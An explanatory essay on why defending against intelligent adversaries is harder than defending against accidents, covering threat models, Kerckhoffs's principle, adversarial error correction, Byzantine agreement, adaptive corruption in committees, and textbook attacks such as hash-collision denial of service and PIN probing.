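# Defending against an intelligent adversary: why it is harder than defending against fixed threats

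## Accidents, fixed attacks and intelligent opponents

Security engineering is the design of systems that have to keep working while somebody tries to break them. It shares many tools, such as spare capacity, alarms and inspections, with reliability engineering, which deals with wear, weather and honest mistakes. The height of a flood does not depend on the dam's weak spots, but a burglar who notices that a window has an older catch than the door can break in there on a night when the family is away. A defence that has long withstood accidents can therefore fail the first time an opponent attacks it, and work in cryptography, computer science and game theory has made substantial progress in explaining why.

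*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) discusses the design of cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of coded messages that machines on a network use to establish each other's identity. These protocols are hard to get right, even though they have only about two to five messages. One published protocol had a serious flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, which Needham had helped design, had one that went unnoticed for seventeen. Anderson and Needham attributed this to the network, because an opponent who controls it can make it return answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called such a network Satan's computer.

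"Programming Satan's Computer" contrasts Satan's computer with Murphy's, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Murphy's computer is the everyday case of a more or less good computer running a probably rather bad program. In his foreword to Anderson's 2001 textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier drew the distinction slightly differently. His Murphy's computer suffers random errors and mistakes, and engineers know a fair amount about writing programs that withstand them. Satan's computer has an intelligent adversary inside it who makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time, repeatedly. Schneier's version is sharper because it isolates the one difference between the two cases, which is who or what picks the moment of failure.

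The idea is older than computer security. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes a 1950 passage in which Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, asked whether the scientist's enemy, disorder, was a Manichaean devil or an Augustinian one. The Manichaean devil is a force that opposes order, while the Augustinian devil is only the absence of order.

### Five kinds of threat

Several kinds of threat fall between accidents and intelligent opponents. One can rank them by how much the source of harm responds to the defence.

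Random faults, such as a rusted bolt or a power line brought down by a storm, do not respond to what the defender does. The defender can count them and plan for them, as long as conditions stay roughly the same.

A fixed attack is designed by a person but doesn't change after its release. For example, someone releases a program that tries the same two hundred factory passwords on every device it reaches, and never updates it. An owner who changes the password to one not on the list is permanently safe from that program. Random faults have no designer, but they also stay the same when the defence changes, so both count as *fixed threats*.

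Bacteria adapt to an antibiotic blindly, without any plan. The drug kills the susceptible cells, the few with a protective mutation multiply, and after enough generations the old dose no longer works. The harm therefore depends on the defence. But selection works only on variants that already exist and survive, so bacteria cannot prepare for a drug they have never encountered, or keep a useful mutation in reserve until the hospital has run out of alternatives.

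An adversary here means an agent that wants the defence to fail and chooses its actions to that end. An *adaptive* adversary chooses each step based on what it has seen so far. It can read the defence's manual, and it can take a step that gains nothing now in order to make a later attack possible.

The hardest case is an adaptive adversary who is faster, better informed or better at finding attacks than the defender. Defenders usually work by imagining what they would do in the attacker's place. This is already difficult with an opponent of equal ability, as Schneier illustrates with a line from the science-fiction editor John W. Campbell about aliens who think as well as humans but not like them. A more capable opponent will find some attacks that the defender would never have thought of.

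None of this ranks threats by the damage they do. Earthquakes kill more people than pickpockets.

### Two meanings of "passive"

The word "passive" can be confusing here because it has two common meanings that nearly contradict each other. In ordinary use, a passive threat is one that does not respond, like rust, but cryptographers use the word for an opponent who only listens. In *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance*, which the Internet Architecture Board published after Edward Snowden's disclosures, Barnes, Schneier and colleagues (2015) warn that the term has nothing to do with effort. They call an attack passive if it reads traffic without modifying it, and active if it modifies the traffic.

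Their idealised passive attacker can observe every packet at any point along the path, read the data stored on machines in between, and share what it learns with other such attackers. They remark that before 2013 most people outside network security would have thought this assumption close to paranoid. Encryption generally hides the contents of messages, but the attacker can still infer a good deal. The size of a transfer can reveal which web page somebody fetched. If two network addresses contact the same mail server, favourite websites and game servers at similar hours, they may well belong to one person.

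In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how far an eavesdropper can get against a cipher just by listening, without delaying, altering or forging messages. He considered simple substitution, where a secret table replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26! such tables, roughly 4 × 10²⁶. An eavesdropper with 15 letters of enciphered English will usually find that many tables still give a sensible reading; with 50 letters, usually only one does.

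A passive adversary can only observe, so the two ends of the conversation cannot detect it. An active adversary can do more but risks being noticed. The theory of distributed computing uses the same terms, and *The power of the adversary* (Abraham) gives "honest-but-curious" as another name for the passive kind. A machine under such an adversary's control follows the rules exactly and passes on everything it sees. Unlike rust, which is a fixed threat, a passive adversary is an intelligent opponent, even though it cannot interfere.

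### Threat models and Kerckhoffs's principle

No defence holds against an opponent who can do anything. A designer therefore writes down a *threat model*, the assumptions about what an adversary can do, knows and wants. Abraham lists the decisions this involves for a system spread over many machines. The designer must decide whether the machines under the adversary's control only leak information or can also stop, drop messages, or behave in any way. The designer must also decide how much computing power the adversary has, how much it can see of the traffic and of the other machines' memory, whether it must pick its victims before the system starts or can pick them as it goes, and whether it can move from one victim to another. A defence that works under one set of assumptions may be worthless under another.

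Threat models also become less adequate over time. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Security Considerations Guidelines*, described the model that designers of Internet protocols have commonly used. It covers attackers who eavesdrop or tamper but, as Farrell (2019) points out, it assumes that nobody has compromised the machines at either end. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, judged the model still valid but no longer sufficient, because the machine at the other end may be malicious or under an attacker's control. An adversary has a reason to look for what the model leaves out, whereas an accident is no more likely because the model omits it.

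Cryptographers usually assume that the opponent knows the design. This assumption goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second is that the system must not require secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. Only the key, a word or number that the correspondents agree on and can change, remains secret. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern rule that the security of a cryptographic system must depend only on the choice of its keys, and that the designer should treat everything else as public.

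Kerckhoffs argued on practical grounds against relying on secrecy about the tables, codebooks and apparatus. He wrote that even if no clerk is suspected of treason, when too many people hold such a secret, any engagement involving one of them may reveal it. He gave the example of a Spaniard who, during the Napoleonic war in Spain, stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

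Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think that readers often forget another of the six requirements, that the correspondents can change the key at will. Without it the principle would help little, since keys leak too. Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Kerckhoffs thought it essential that an army could change its keys, but he also thought it a mistake to rely on its doing so in the middle of a long campaign.

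Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system, and he answered the objection that a real codebreaker often does not. If the codebreaker is unsure which of three types of cipher is in use, the type can be treated as part of the key, so the assumption concedes less than it appears to. He also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because the enemy should be expected to discover the system eventually. A wiki entry at Tel Aviv University, also titled *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, cites a former official of the US National Security Agency's computer security centre as saying that the standard assumption there was that serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin.

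The principle does not require anyone to publish a design. According to the same entry, British codebreakers had difficulty with the German Enigma machine because they did not know how its keyboard keys were connected to its rotors. Hiding a design can slow an opponent, but it is a mistake to depend on secrecy. Secrecy makes no difference against a fixed threat such as rain, which cannot exploit knowledge of a roof's design.

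### Average loss and worst-case loss

The difference between Murphy and Satan has a short mathematical statement. Let x stand for an event that the defence may meet (a gust of wind, a garbled message, a blow to the door) and L(x) for the loss that follows. Accidents come from some probability distribution, in which x has probability p(x). An engineer who wants reliability tries to keep the average small:

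average loss = Σ p(x) · L(x), summed over all x

An engineer who wants security has to keep down the largest value that an opponent can bring about:

worst-case loss = max L(x), over all x within the adversary's reach

The threat model settles what lies within reach. The probability p(x) does not appear in the second expression at all.

Suppose a front-door lock springs open when it is jolted in one particular way, and wind and slamming produce this jolt once in ten million knocks. If an open door costs the owner £20,000, the fault costs an average of a fifth of a penny per knock. A locksmith concerned only with weather and slamming would be right to ignore it. But a burglar who has learned of the jolt produces it deliberately, and the owner loses £20,000 on the first knock. If the maker altered the lock so that the jolt occurred by chance ten times less often, the already negligible average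 loss from accidents would fall by nine tenths. The burglar could still open the door, and could do the same at every other house with that model of lock.

Anderson and Needham describe a real example of this. Some electricity meters run on prepaid tokens that customers buy in a shop. In one system, the designers protected the amount of credit on the token but not the tariff code, which sets the price per unit. A random error would seldom have turned that code into a valid and absurdly low price, but people could make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost forever. Finding the worst case does not always take brilliance. According to surveys that Anderson and Needham cite, the great majority of actual security failures in banking systems and utility meters came from opportunistic use of blunders in design and management, and direct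 attacks on the cipher were rare.

Both formulas are idealisations. Reliability engineers also design for extremes, such as the highest flood in a century, though they still choose the extreme by how often it occurs. A real burglar may miss the worst x, or may want the television and have no interest in doing the greatest possible damage. The maximum is then an upper bound on the loss, pessimistic in Shannon's sense. And if the defence itself contains an element of chance, such as a random key k with probability q(k), the opponent has to choose x without knowing k:

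worst-case loss with a secret key = max over x of Σ q(k) · L(x, k), summed over all k

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the opponent in this last formula picks x with full knowledge of the design, so the average is only over the key. A defender who chooses the design with the smallest worst case is following game theory's minimax rule.

If an adversary can cause any event that the weather can, the worst-case loss is never below the average loss, because the adversary could match that average by drawing x at random from the same distribution as the weather. The two losses are equal only if every event that the weather produces does the greatest possible harm.

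### What "harder" means

That inequality compares an opponent with accidents from the same range of events. It does not make every adversary worse than every accident, because an earthquake can do things that no burglar can. Some features of intelligence even favour the defender, since a burglar, unlike frost, may be deterred by a fine. Abraham mentions "covert" adversaries, a model of opponents who fear being detected and punished.

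An extra power may help an adversary in some systems but not in others. *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols* (Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues, 2001) compares an adversary who decides beforehand which participants to take over with one who decides along the way. In one example, a sender holds two bits and passes the first to one receiver, then the second to another. The adversary can take over the sender and the first receiver, but not the second receiver, and wants the second receiver to end up with 0 whenever the two bits are equal. An adaptive adversary takes over the first receiver and reads the first bit. If it is 0, the adversary does nothing more. If it is 1, the adversary takes over the sender before the second message goes out and sends 0 instead. An adversary who must choose beforehand can guarantee the same result only by taking over the sender in every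 run, including those in which there was nothing to change. The protocol is insecure against an adaptive adversary, even though it is provably secure against one who chooses beforehand.

Canetti and colleagues proved that, under the definition of security they were using, adaptivity makes a difference against active adversaries when there are three or more participants. It made no difference against passive adversaries when the number of participants was small. To the researchers' surprise, it made no difference even against active adversaries under a rival definition, which requires, among other things, that all participants commit to their inputs before the adversary learns any output. Abraham notes a simpler case in which a protocol contains no randomness. An adversary then loses nothing by choosing in advance, because it can predict how the run will go.

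Anyone who claims that an intelligent opponent is harder to defend against therefore needs to explain what makes it harder. The opponent may pick the worst case, probe the system and learn from its responses, or move after the defender has moved. It may need only one gap, while the defender has to close them all. It may also corrupt the evidence the defender relies on, or simply be more capable. Each of these can be present or absent in a given system, and they differ in how much difficulty they add.

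Defending against an intelligent adversary is harder, but it is far from impossible. Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting a message does not change the probabilities an enemy assigns to what it might say, even if the enemy has unlimited time and manpower to study it. He proved that such ciphers exist, but they require a lot of key. There must be at least as many possible keys as possible messages, and for a continuous stream of text the correspondents must use up fresh key at least as fast as they send information.

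## Chosen faults do more damage than random faults

An adversary who can cause everything that the weather causes will do at least as much harm as the weather. We can calculate how much more harm the adversary does for error-correcting codes, which add spare bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage that occurred in transit.

The simplest code sends every bit three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote among the three copies. Suppose that a message has 1,000 bits, so that 3,000 bits go over the line, and that 1% of these flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The receiver gets a message bit wrong only if at least two of its three copies flip. If each copy flips independently with probability p = 0.01, this happens with probability

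3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

Thirty random flips ruin about 0.3 message bits on average, and roughly three messages in four arrive intact. An opponent who can choose where the 30 flips go will flip two copies of each bit they want to change. That ruins 15 message bits, fifty times as many, and in a payment order those could be the bits that encode the amount.

Sending more copies of each bit reduces the damage from noise but not from this opponent. With five copies, random flips at a rate of 1% ruin about 0.01 message bits on average. The opponent needs three flips to ruin a message bit, and 1% of the 5,000 bits sent is 50 flips, enough to ruin 16. The gap also widens as the flip rate, p, falls. With three copies, damage from random flips falls with the square of p, while damage from chosen flips falls only in proportion to p. At a flip rate of 0.1%, the opponent therefore does 500 times as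 much damage to a long message as noise does.

### Transmission rates under random and chosen errors

Better codes spread each message bit over the whole transmission instead of guarding it separately. The usual measure of their efficiency is the rate, the number of message bits per bit sent, which is 1/3 for threefold repetition. Shannon showed that for long messages and random flips with probability p, below one half, a sender can come as close as desired to the rate

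1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

with almost no risk of error, and cannot reliably exceed it. H is the binary entropy function. It measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver is about whether a given bit flipped. It is 0 on a perfect line and 1 when p is one half, at which point the received bits carry no information.

Richard Hamming, another founder of coding theory, assumed only that the number of errors was limited and that they could occur anywhere. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, describe the two approaches as schools of thought that have diverged since the field began, and note that results in Hamming's harsher setting are much weaker.

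Counting the possible strings explains why. The sender encodes each message as a string of N bits, called its codeword. Random noise nearly always produces one of about 2^(H(p)·N) patterns of flips, so each codeword has a set of about that many strings that the receiver is likely to see. There are 2^N strings in all, which leaves room for about 2^((1 − H(p))·N) codewords. The sets for different codewords can overlap slightly, because noise rarely produces a string in the overlap.

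If two codewords differ in 2pN places or fewer, an opponent can change half of those places, which takes at most pN flips, and the receiver cannot tell which of the two the sender meant. Any two codewords therefore have to differ in more than 2pN places. The standard way to guarantee this is to pick codewords one at a time and, after each pick, rule out every string within 2pN places of that codeword. Each pick rules out about 2^(H(2p)·N) strings, so the sender gets at least about 2^((1 − H(2p))·N) codewords, which is a rate of 1 − H(2p).

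| Share of bits flipped (p) | Random flips: 1 − H(p) | Chosen flips: 1 − H(2p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0 |

At an 11% error rate, sending a million-bit message takes about 2 million bits against random noise and about 4.2 million against an opponent who chooses the errors. The first column gives a proven limit, while the second gives only what the standard construction guarantees. According to Guruswami and Smith, the best possible rate against chosen errors is unknown in general, though it is certainly much lower than Shannon's rate for random errors.

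If an adversary can flip 25% of the bits, no code with a positive rate lets the receiver recover the message uniquely. At any single position, at most about half of all pairs of codewords differ, which happens when half the codewords have a 0 there and half have a 1. Averaged over all positions, two codewords therefore differ in at most about half their places, so at least one pair differs in no more than that. Flipping a quarter of the bits is enough to move one of these codewords to the midpoint between them, where the receiver can't tell which was sent.

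Guruswami and Smith showed that an opponent who can flip more than a quarter of the bits can defeat every code with a positive rate, using a simple attack that handles each bit without remembering the others. The opponent picks another codeword at random beforehand, then flips each transmitted bit that differs from it with probability one half. The two codewords differ in about half their places, so the attack flips about a quarter of the bits, and the received string could equally well have come from either codeword.

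Codes designed to correct errors chosen by an adversary are also useful on lines without one, because they assume nothing about where errors fall. Guruswami and Smith mention other codes that come close to Shannon's limit when bit flips are independent but fail badly when errors arrive in long bursts.

### Shared secrets and limited opponents

The opponent in the repetition example has to know which sent bits are copies of the same message bit. Suppose the sender and receiver share a secret random order and a secret random string of 3,000 bits. The sender makes the three copies, shuffles all 3,000 bits into the secret order, and then flips each bit where the secret string has a 1. The receiver undoes both steps. The opponent sees only a random-looking string and cannot tell which bits are copies of each other, so any 30 flips it chooses ruin 0.29 message bits on average, the same as 30 flips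 at random positions. With better codes, the same method brings the rate back up to nearly 1 − H(p).

This requires a long secret key, because specifying a random order of 3,000 items takes about 30,000 bits, ten times the length of the transmission. In 1994 Richard Lipton found a way to use a much shorter key by assuming that the opponent has limited computing power, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the message length. The sender and receiver share a short random seed and expand it with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no such opponent can tell from true randomness. If the chosen flips did noticeably more harm under the generator's order than under a truly random one, the opponent could use that difference to tell the two apart.

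Lipton thought this assumption was realistic. *Relaxed Locally Correctable Codes in Computationally Bounded Channels* (2018) reports his argument that many real channels lie between pure noise and an opponent with unlimited time.

Silvio Micali and colleagues later replaced the shared secret with a public key. Their method uses *list decoding*, in which the receiver produces a short list of candidate messages instead of one. Such codes exist at rates close to 1 − H(p) even against an all-powerful opponent, because the receiver can list both messages when their clouds overlap. The sender signs the message with a private key before encoding it, and the receiver discards every candidate without a valid signature. Guruswami and Smith point out that both this result and Lipton's need some advance arrangement and depend on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible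 to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

Guruswami and Smith removed the need for the sender and receiver to arrange anything in advance. In their codes, the sender makes random choices and hides a description of them in the transmission, where the receiver can find it but an opponent with limited computing time cannot. In return, the designer has to fix a limit on the opponent's running time, and the receiver gets a short list of possible messages instead of one. Guruswami and Smith also considered an opponent who must choose the pattern of flips before seeing the transmission. Against that opponent, the sender's random choices are enough to reach a rate of 1 − H(p) with a single decoded message. Much of the damage from chosen errors therefore comes from the opponent seeing the codeword first.

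All these methods limit where the opponent can usefully place errors, but not how many errors there are. *Error Correction by Structural Simplicity* (2015) notes that the earlier work on limited opponents assumes a known cap on the error rate. If an opponent can flip half of all the bits, the message can't be recovered, even with a secret.

### Crashed machines and lying machines

Computers that have to agree with each other face a similar problem. For example, a bank may keep copies of its accounts on several machines, which must all process the same payments in the same order. The mildest fault is a crash, after which a machine sends nothing more. A machine with a *Byzantine* fault may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to different machines. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, who imagined generals camped around an enemy city in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*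 (1982). The generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors.

Engineers had generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor. In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that a single lying processor can defeat any traditional three-processor method.

The argument involves three people, a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must act alike, and they must follow the order if the commander is loyal. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying, in which case the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack, or the commander is the traitor and gave the two lieutenants different orders. The first lieutenant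 has the same evidence in both cases, so must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from the first lieutenant must retreat. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, although they must act alike. *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019) makes the general point that if two parties accuse each other without proof, the third cannot decide whom to trust.

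Further rounds of messages do not help. The lecture notes of Roughgarden (2021) give a proof that covers every possible method. In the proof, six machines connected in a ring start with inconsistent data and all run a method that supposedly works for three. Each pair of neighbours receives the same messages as it would in a three-machine system in which the third machine was lying. The method would therefore have to give correct answers all around the ring, but those answers contradict each other.

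The result extends to larger numbers. If a method worked for 3f machines of which f might lie, three machines could use it to tolerate one liar by each playing the part of f machines. Since three machines can't tolerate one liar, agreement requires at least 3f + 1 machines when f might lie. Lamport and his co-authors gave a method that works with that many.

A system needs fewer machines to survive crashes than to survive machines that send false answers. The blog Decentralized Thoughts explains the difference by counting. Suppose up to f of n machines may be faulty. A machine can't wait for more than n − f answers, because the others may never come. Any two groups of n − f machines have at least n − 2f members in common. If faulty machines only crash, one common member is enough to carry a decision from one group to the other, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If they can send false answers,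 up to f of the common members may give the two groups conflicting ones. The groups then need at least f + 1 common members, so n must be at least 3f + 1. To survive ten faults, a system needs 21 machines if the faulty ones only crash and 31 if they can send false answers.

Digital signatures reduce this difference. A lieutenant cannot forge the commander's signature, so it can no longer pass off a false order as the commander's. According to Lamport's note on the 1980 result, 2f + 1 machines are then enough to tolerate f faulty ones. If every message arrives within a known time, a method by Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong lets a sender broadcast consistently when all but one of the machines are corrupt.

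This depends on messages arriving promptly. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019) presents a 1988 theorem that the higher number of machines is needed again when messages can take an unknown time, even with signatures. Suppose there are three machines, A, B and C, where B is the liar and the network between A and C is slow. A can't distinguish a slow C from a crashed one, so it has to decide after communicating only with B, and C has to do the same. B sends A and C conflicting messages and signs both. By the time A and C can compare the signatures, they have already decided differently.

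These bounds give the number of liars a system can withstand, but not the probability that there will be more. Engineers first used the Byzantine model for severe hardware faults in aircraft control systems. In *Byzantine Failures and Security*, Gaertner (2003) warned that the probability that the assumed limit holds is difficult to compute for attackers, unlike for hardware. If each of four machines fails independently with probability 0.001, two or more fail together about six times in a million. But an attacker who finds a flaw in software that all four run can take over all of them. Gaertner added that tolerating Byzantine faults does not help keep data secret.

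### Corruption before and after the draw

Agreement among many machines is slow because every pair may need to exchange messages. A thousand machines form about half a million pairs, while 25 machines form 300. Designers therefore often leave the decision to a small committee drawn at random.

Suppose that an adversary controls 200 of the 1,000 machines before the draw. A committee of 25 then has five corrupt members on average. The probability of a corrupt majority, 13 or more, is

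Σ C(200, k) · C(800, 25 − k) / C(1000, 25), summed over k = 13 to 25

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. It comes to about 0.03%, or one draw in 3,300. That is a small risk if the system draws one committee a day, since the first bad one would come after nine years on average. At one draw a minute it would come after little more than two days, and the committee would have to be larger.

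An adaptive adversary can wait until the committee is drawn and then take over 13 of its 25 members. This requires 13 machines instead of 200, and it succeeds every time. If the adversary had to choose 13 machines before the draw, the chance that all of them would be on the committee would be about 1 in 3 × 10²².

Canetti, Feige and colleagues used a similar example to explain the difference in *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (1996). A dealer splits a secret among a small random group so that all the members are needed to reconstruct it, then publishes the list of members. Suppose the group has ten members and an adversary can take over 100 of 1,000 parties. An adversary who must choose the 100 in advance catches the whole group about once in 15 billion attempts, while one who can read the list first needs to take over only the ten members.

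Corrupting a party late also gives the adversary whatever records that party has kept. Canetti and Feige's group found that known techniques could protect against adaptive adversaries as long as honest parties reliably erased old data. They thought this was often too much to expect. An operating system may mark old memory as free without wiping it, and users write down their passwords. Much of the group's work went into encryption that stays secure even when nobody erases anything.

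Some of the fastest methods of agreement fail against an adaptive adversary, which chooses its victims while the method runs. Lewko and Lewko (2013), in *On the Complexity of Asynchronous Agreement Against Powerful Adversaries*, discuss a method by Bruce Kapron and colleagues in which committees elect smaller committees until one is left to decide. It tolerates nearly a third of the machines lying and takes very little time even in large networks, provided that the adversary chose its victims at the start. An adaptive adversary can wait for the last committee and corrupt it. Lewko and Lewko also proved that, against an adversary who can keep wiping the memory of a changing set of machines, any method that is essentially certain to finish correctly needs time that grows exponentially with the number of machines. The difference in speed may not be due to adaptivity alone, because the fast method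 also accepts a small chance of failure. How much each factor contributes was still an open question.

### Secret self-selection

A committee can avoid late corruption if the adversary does not know who is on it. Chen and Micali (2016) designed *Algorand*, a public ledger for payments, on this principle. They assumed an adversary that can corrupt any user instantly and coordinate all the corrupt users perfectly, as long as honest users still hold two thirds of the money. Such an adversary could easily take over an entire committee if it knew the members.

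*Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) describes how Algorand users find out privately whether they belong to the committee. Each user runs a *verifiable random function* on public data with a private key. The function returns an unpredictable number, which determines whether the user has a role, and a proof that anyone can check. A member stays silent until it is time to send a message, then attaches the proof to it. The adversary can now identify the member, but the message is already spreading. Chen and Micali compared recalling it to a government trying to put a message "virally spread by WikiLeaks" back into the bottle.

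Reaching agreement takes several steps, so a committee member who sent a message in one step would be an easy target in the next. Chen and Micali therefore had a new committee select itself at every step, and they proved that the method still works when all the members change each time. Members do not know who will follow them and pass on no secret information, so an adversary gains little by corrupting someone who has already sent a message.

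The draw also has to be out of the adversary's control. If its public random data came from the last block, the most recent batch of payments in the ledger, a user who helps to assemble that block could try slightly different payments until the draw favored them. Chen and Micali calculated that an adversary with a thousandth of the money could use this method to ensure that every future leader, the user who proposes the next block, was corrupt. They instead used a separately constructed seed that the adversary can neither predict nor influence.

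Algorand's committees also need more than a simple majority of honest members. *IRS* (2023) explains that Algorand sets their expected size so that at least two thirds of the members are honest with high probability. The committee of 25 in the example would have fewer than two thirds honest members in about 4.5% of draws. In Chen and Micali's design, about 1,500 users do the work, whatever the size of the network. If a fifth of a very large population is corrupt, the chance that at least a third of 1,500 randomly drawn members are corrupt is below 10⁻³⁰.

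Self-selection protects members only until they send a message. According to *Secret Quorums* (2024), this is not enough against an adversary who can corrupt a message's sender immediately, while the step is still going on. The paper proposes hiding members' identities throughout the vote, so that others can check that a message comes from a legitimate member without learning which one.

### Colliding entries in hash tables

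An attacker who chooses a program's input can do as much damage as one who chooses its faults. Programs often store data in a *hash table*, a set of many numbered bins. A hash function turns each entry, such as a name or a network address, into a bin number, and the program puts the entry in that bin. To look up an entry, the program computes the number again and searches only that bin. With ordinary data and enough bins, each bin holds an entry or two, and the time to store n entries grows in proportion to n.

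If all the entries land in the same bin, the program has to compare each new one with all those already there. Storing n entries then takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 4 billion for 90,000 entries. If entries are random and there are b bins, the probability that all n land in the same bin is (1/b)^(n − 1), which programmers can safely ignore. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) showed how to make this happen deliberately.

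Crosby and Wallach attacked the programming language Perl, among other targets. Perl's hash function read a string one character at a time and updated a running number that started at 0. They searched through eight-letter strings for half an hour and found 46 that brought this number back to 0. Any sequence of such strings also ends at 0, so by joining three at a time they obtained 46³ strings, about 97,000, that all collided. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds, nearly two hours, to store 90,000 of them. Perl 5.8.0, which had a different hash function, stored the same strings in less than 2 seconds. It took 6,838 seconds to store a set designed for its own function, but 5.6.1 stored that set in less than 2 seconds.

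They also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. Bro took 44.5 minutes of computing time to process about 64,000 chosen packets, compared with 0.86 minutes for the same number of random ones. When packets arrived at 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem could send, a carefully ordered attack made Bro miss 71% of its traffic. An intruder could then have launched another attack undetected.

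The attack works only if the attacker knows the hash function, can supply or predict the entries, and can get enough of them to the program. The web cache Squid slowed by only 38% in Crosby and Wallach's test. The web server Apache accepted at most 100 header fields per request by default, too few for the quadratic growth to matter.

A better hash function is not enough by itself. Cryptographic functions such as MD5 make it very hard to find two inputs with the same full output, but a hash table uses only enough of the output to choose a bin. With about half a million bins, Crosby and Wallach found five colliding inputs a second by trial and error on a 450 MHz processor. They recommended either data structures that stay fast on every input, such as balanced trees, or a hash function that depends on a secret random seed chosen when the program starts. In *universal hashing*, a technique from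 1979, the designer picks the function at random from a family in which any two given entries are unlikely to collide.

If this probability is 1 in 90,000, an attacker who does not know the seed can expect any 90,000 different entries to produce only about 45,000 colliding pairs, instead of 4 billion. This protection makes the program somewhat slower. In one of Crosby and Wallach's tests, with data too large for the processor's fast memory, a universal hash function handled 33 megabytes per second, while the simplest insecure one handled 50.

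By 2003, textbooks recommended universal hashing for such situations, but Crosby and Wallach wrote that programmers did not usually follow the advice. Holmes (2019), in *Efficiently Generating Python Hash Collisions*, recounts that Alexander Klink and a colleague used the attack effectively against web servers in 2011, eight years after it was published.

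## Probing a system and learning from its answers

A secret random seed protects a hash table only while attackers do not know it, and the same is true of keys, passwords and PINs. An attacker who cannot steal the secret may still be able to work it out by trying different inputs and observing how the system responds.

A burglar may need up to 10,000 tries to open a lock with a four-digit code if the lock simply stays shut after a wrong code. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, with at most 10 tries each and 40 altogether. If the lock showed after each try which digits were right, the burglar could enter 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888, work out the whole code from the results, and open the lock by the tenth try.

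Every answer that the burglar could not have predicted carries some information. The burglar starts with log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of uncertainty about the code. A failed first try rules out one code in 10,000 and removes only about 0.00014 bits. A yes-or-no answer gives a full bit if both answers are equally likely, as with "Is the code above 4,999?" A burglar who could ask any such question, and who used each answer to choose a next question that split the remaining codes as evenly as possible, would need at most 14 questions to find the code, even though each answer reveals no more than about one bit.

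CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) describes a flaw in many home Wi-Fi routers, which let new devices join a network with an eight-digit PIN. After a failed attempt, the router's reply revealed whether the first four digits were right, so an attacker could find them in at most 10,000 tries. The last digit was a checksum that anyone could calculate from the others, which left at most 1,000 tries for the second half. An attacker therefore needed at most 11,000 attempts, although there are 100 million eight-digit numbers.

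Even an encrypted answer can leak information. In *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation*, Anderson and Bond describe an attack on the secure processors in which banks keep the keys for customers' PINs. To compute a PIN, the processor encrypts the account number and uses a table to convert the first four symbols of the result, each of which has 16 possible values, into decimal digits. It returns the PIN only in encrypted form, but the calling program supplies the table. A dishonest programmer can first send a table that turns every symbol into 1, and then one that turns the symbol 0 into 0 and all the others into 1. If the two encrypted PINs differ, at least one of the four symbols is 0.

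More such tables reveal which digits the PIN contains. The programmer can then find their order by varying another input, the offset, which banks use to let customers choose their own PINs. The attack takes 15 to 25 queries, so each query yields 0.5 to 0.9 bits on average. The processor could refuse a table full of 1s, but Anderson and Bond point out that two ordinary-looking tables that differ slightly work almost as well.

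### Diffie–Hellman and the man in the middle

An eavesdropper can't ask a system questions and learns only from the messages other people send. Those messages can be of little use, as Diffie and Hellman (1976) showed in *New Directions in Cryptography* by finding a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap.

Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the prime number 23 and the base 5. After each calculation they divide by 23 and keep only the remainder. Alice picks a secret number, 6, and sends Bob 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8. Bob picks 7 and sends 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves 17. Alice then raises Bob's 17 to the power of 6, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of 7. Both get 12, which is their shared key and which neither has sent. The results match because both have calculated 5 to the power of 6 × 7.

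An eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 8 and 17, and needs to find one of the secret exponents. With such small numbers this is easy. The successive powers of 5 leave remainders of 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8 when divided by 23, so Alice's secret must be 6. But the eavesdropper's work grows much faster than Alice's as the prime gets longer. For a prime of 200 bits, Diffie and Hellman estimated that Alice would need at most 400 multiplications and an eavesdropper about 10³⁰ operations.

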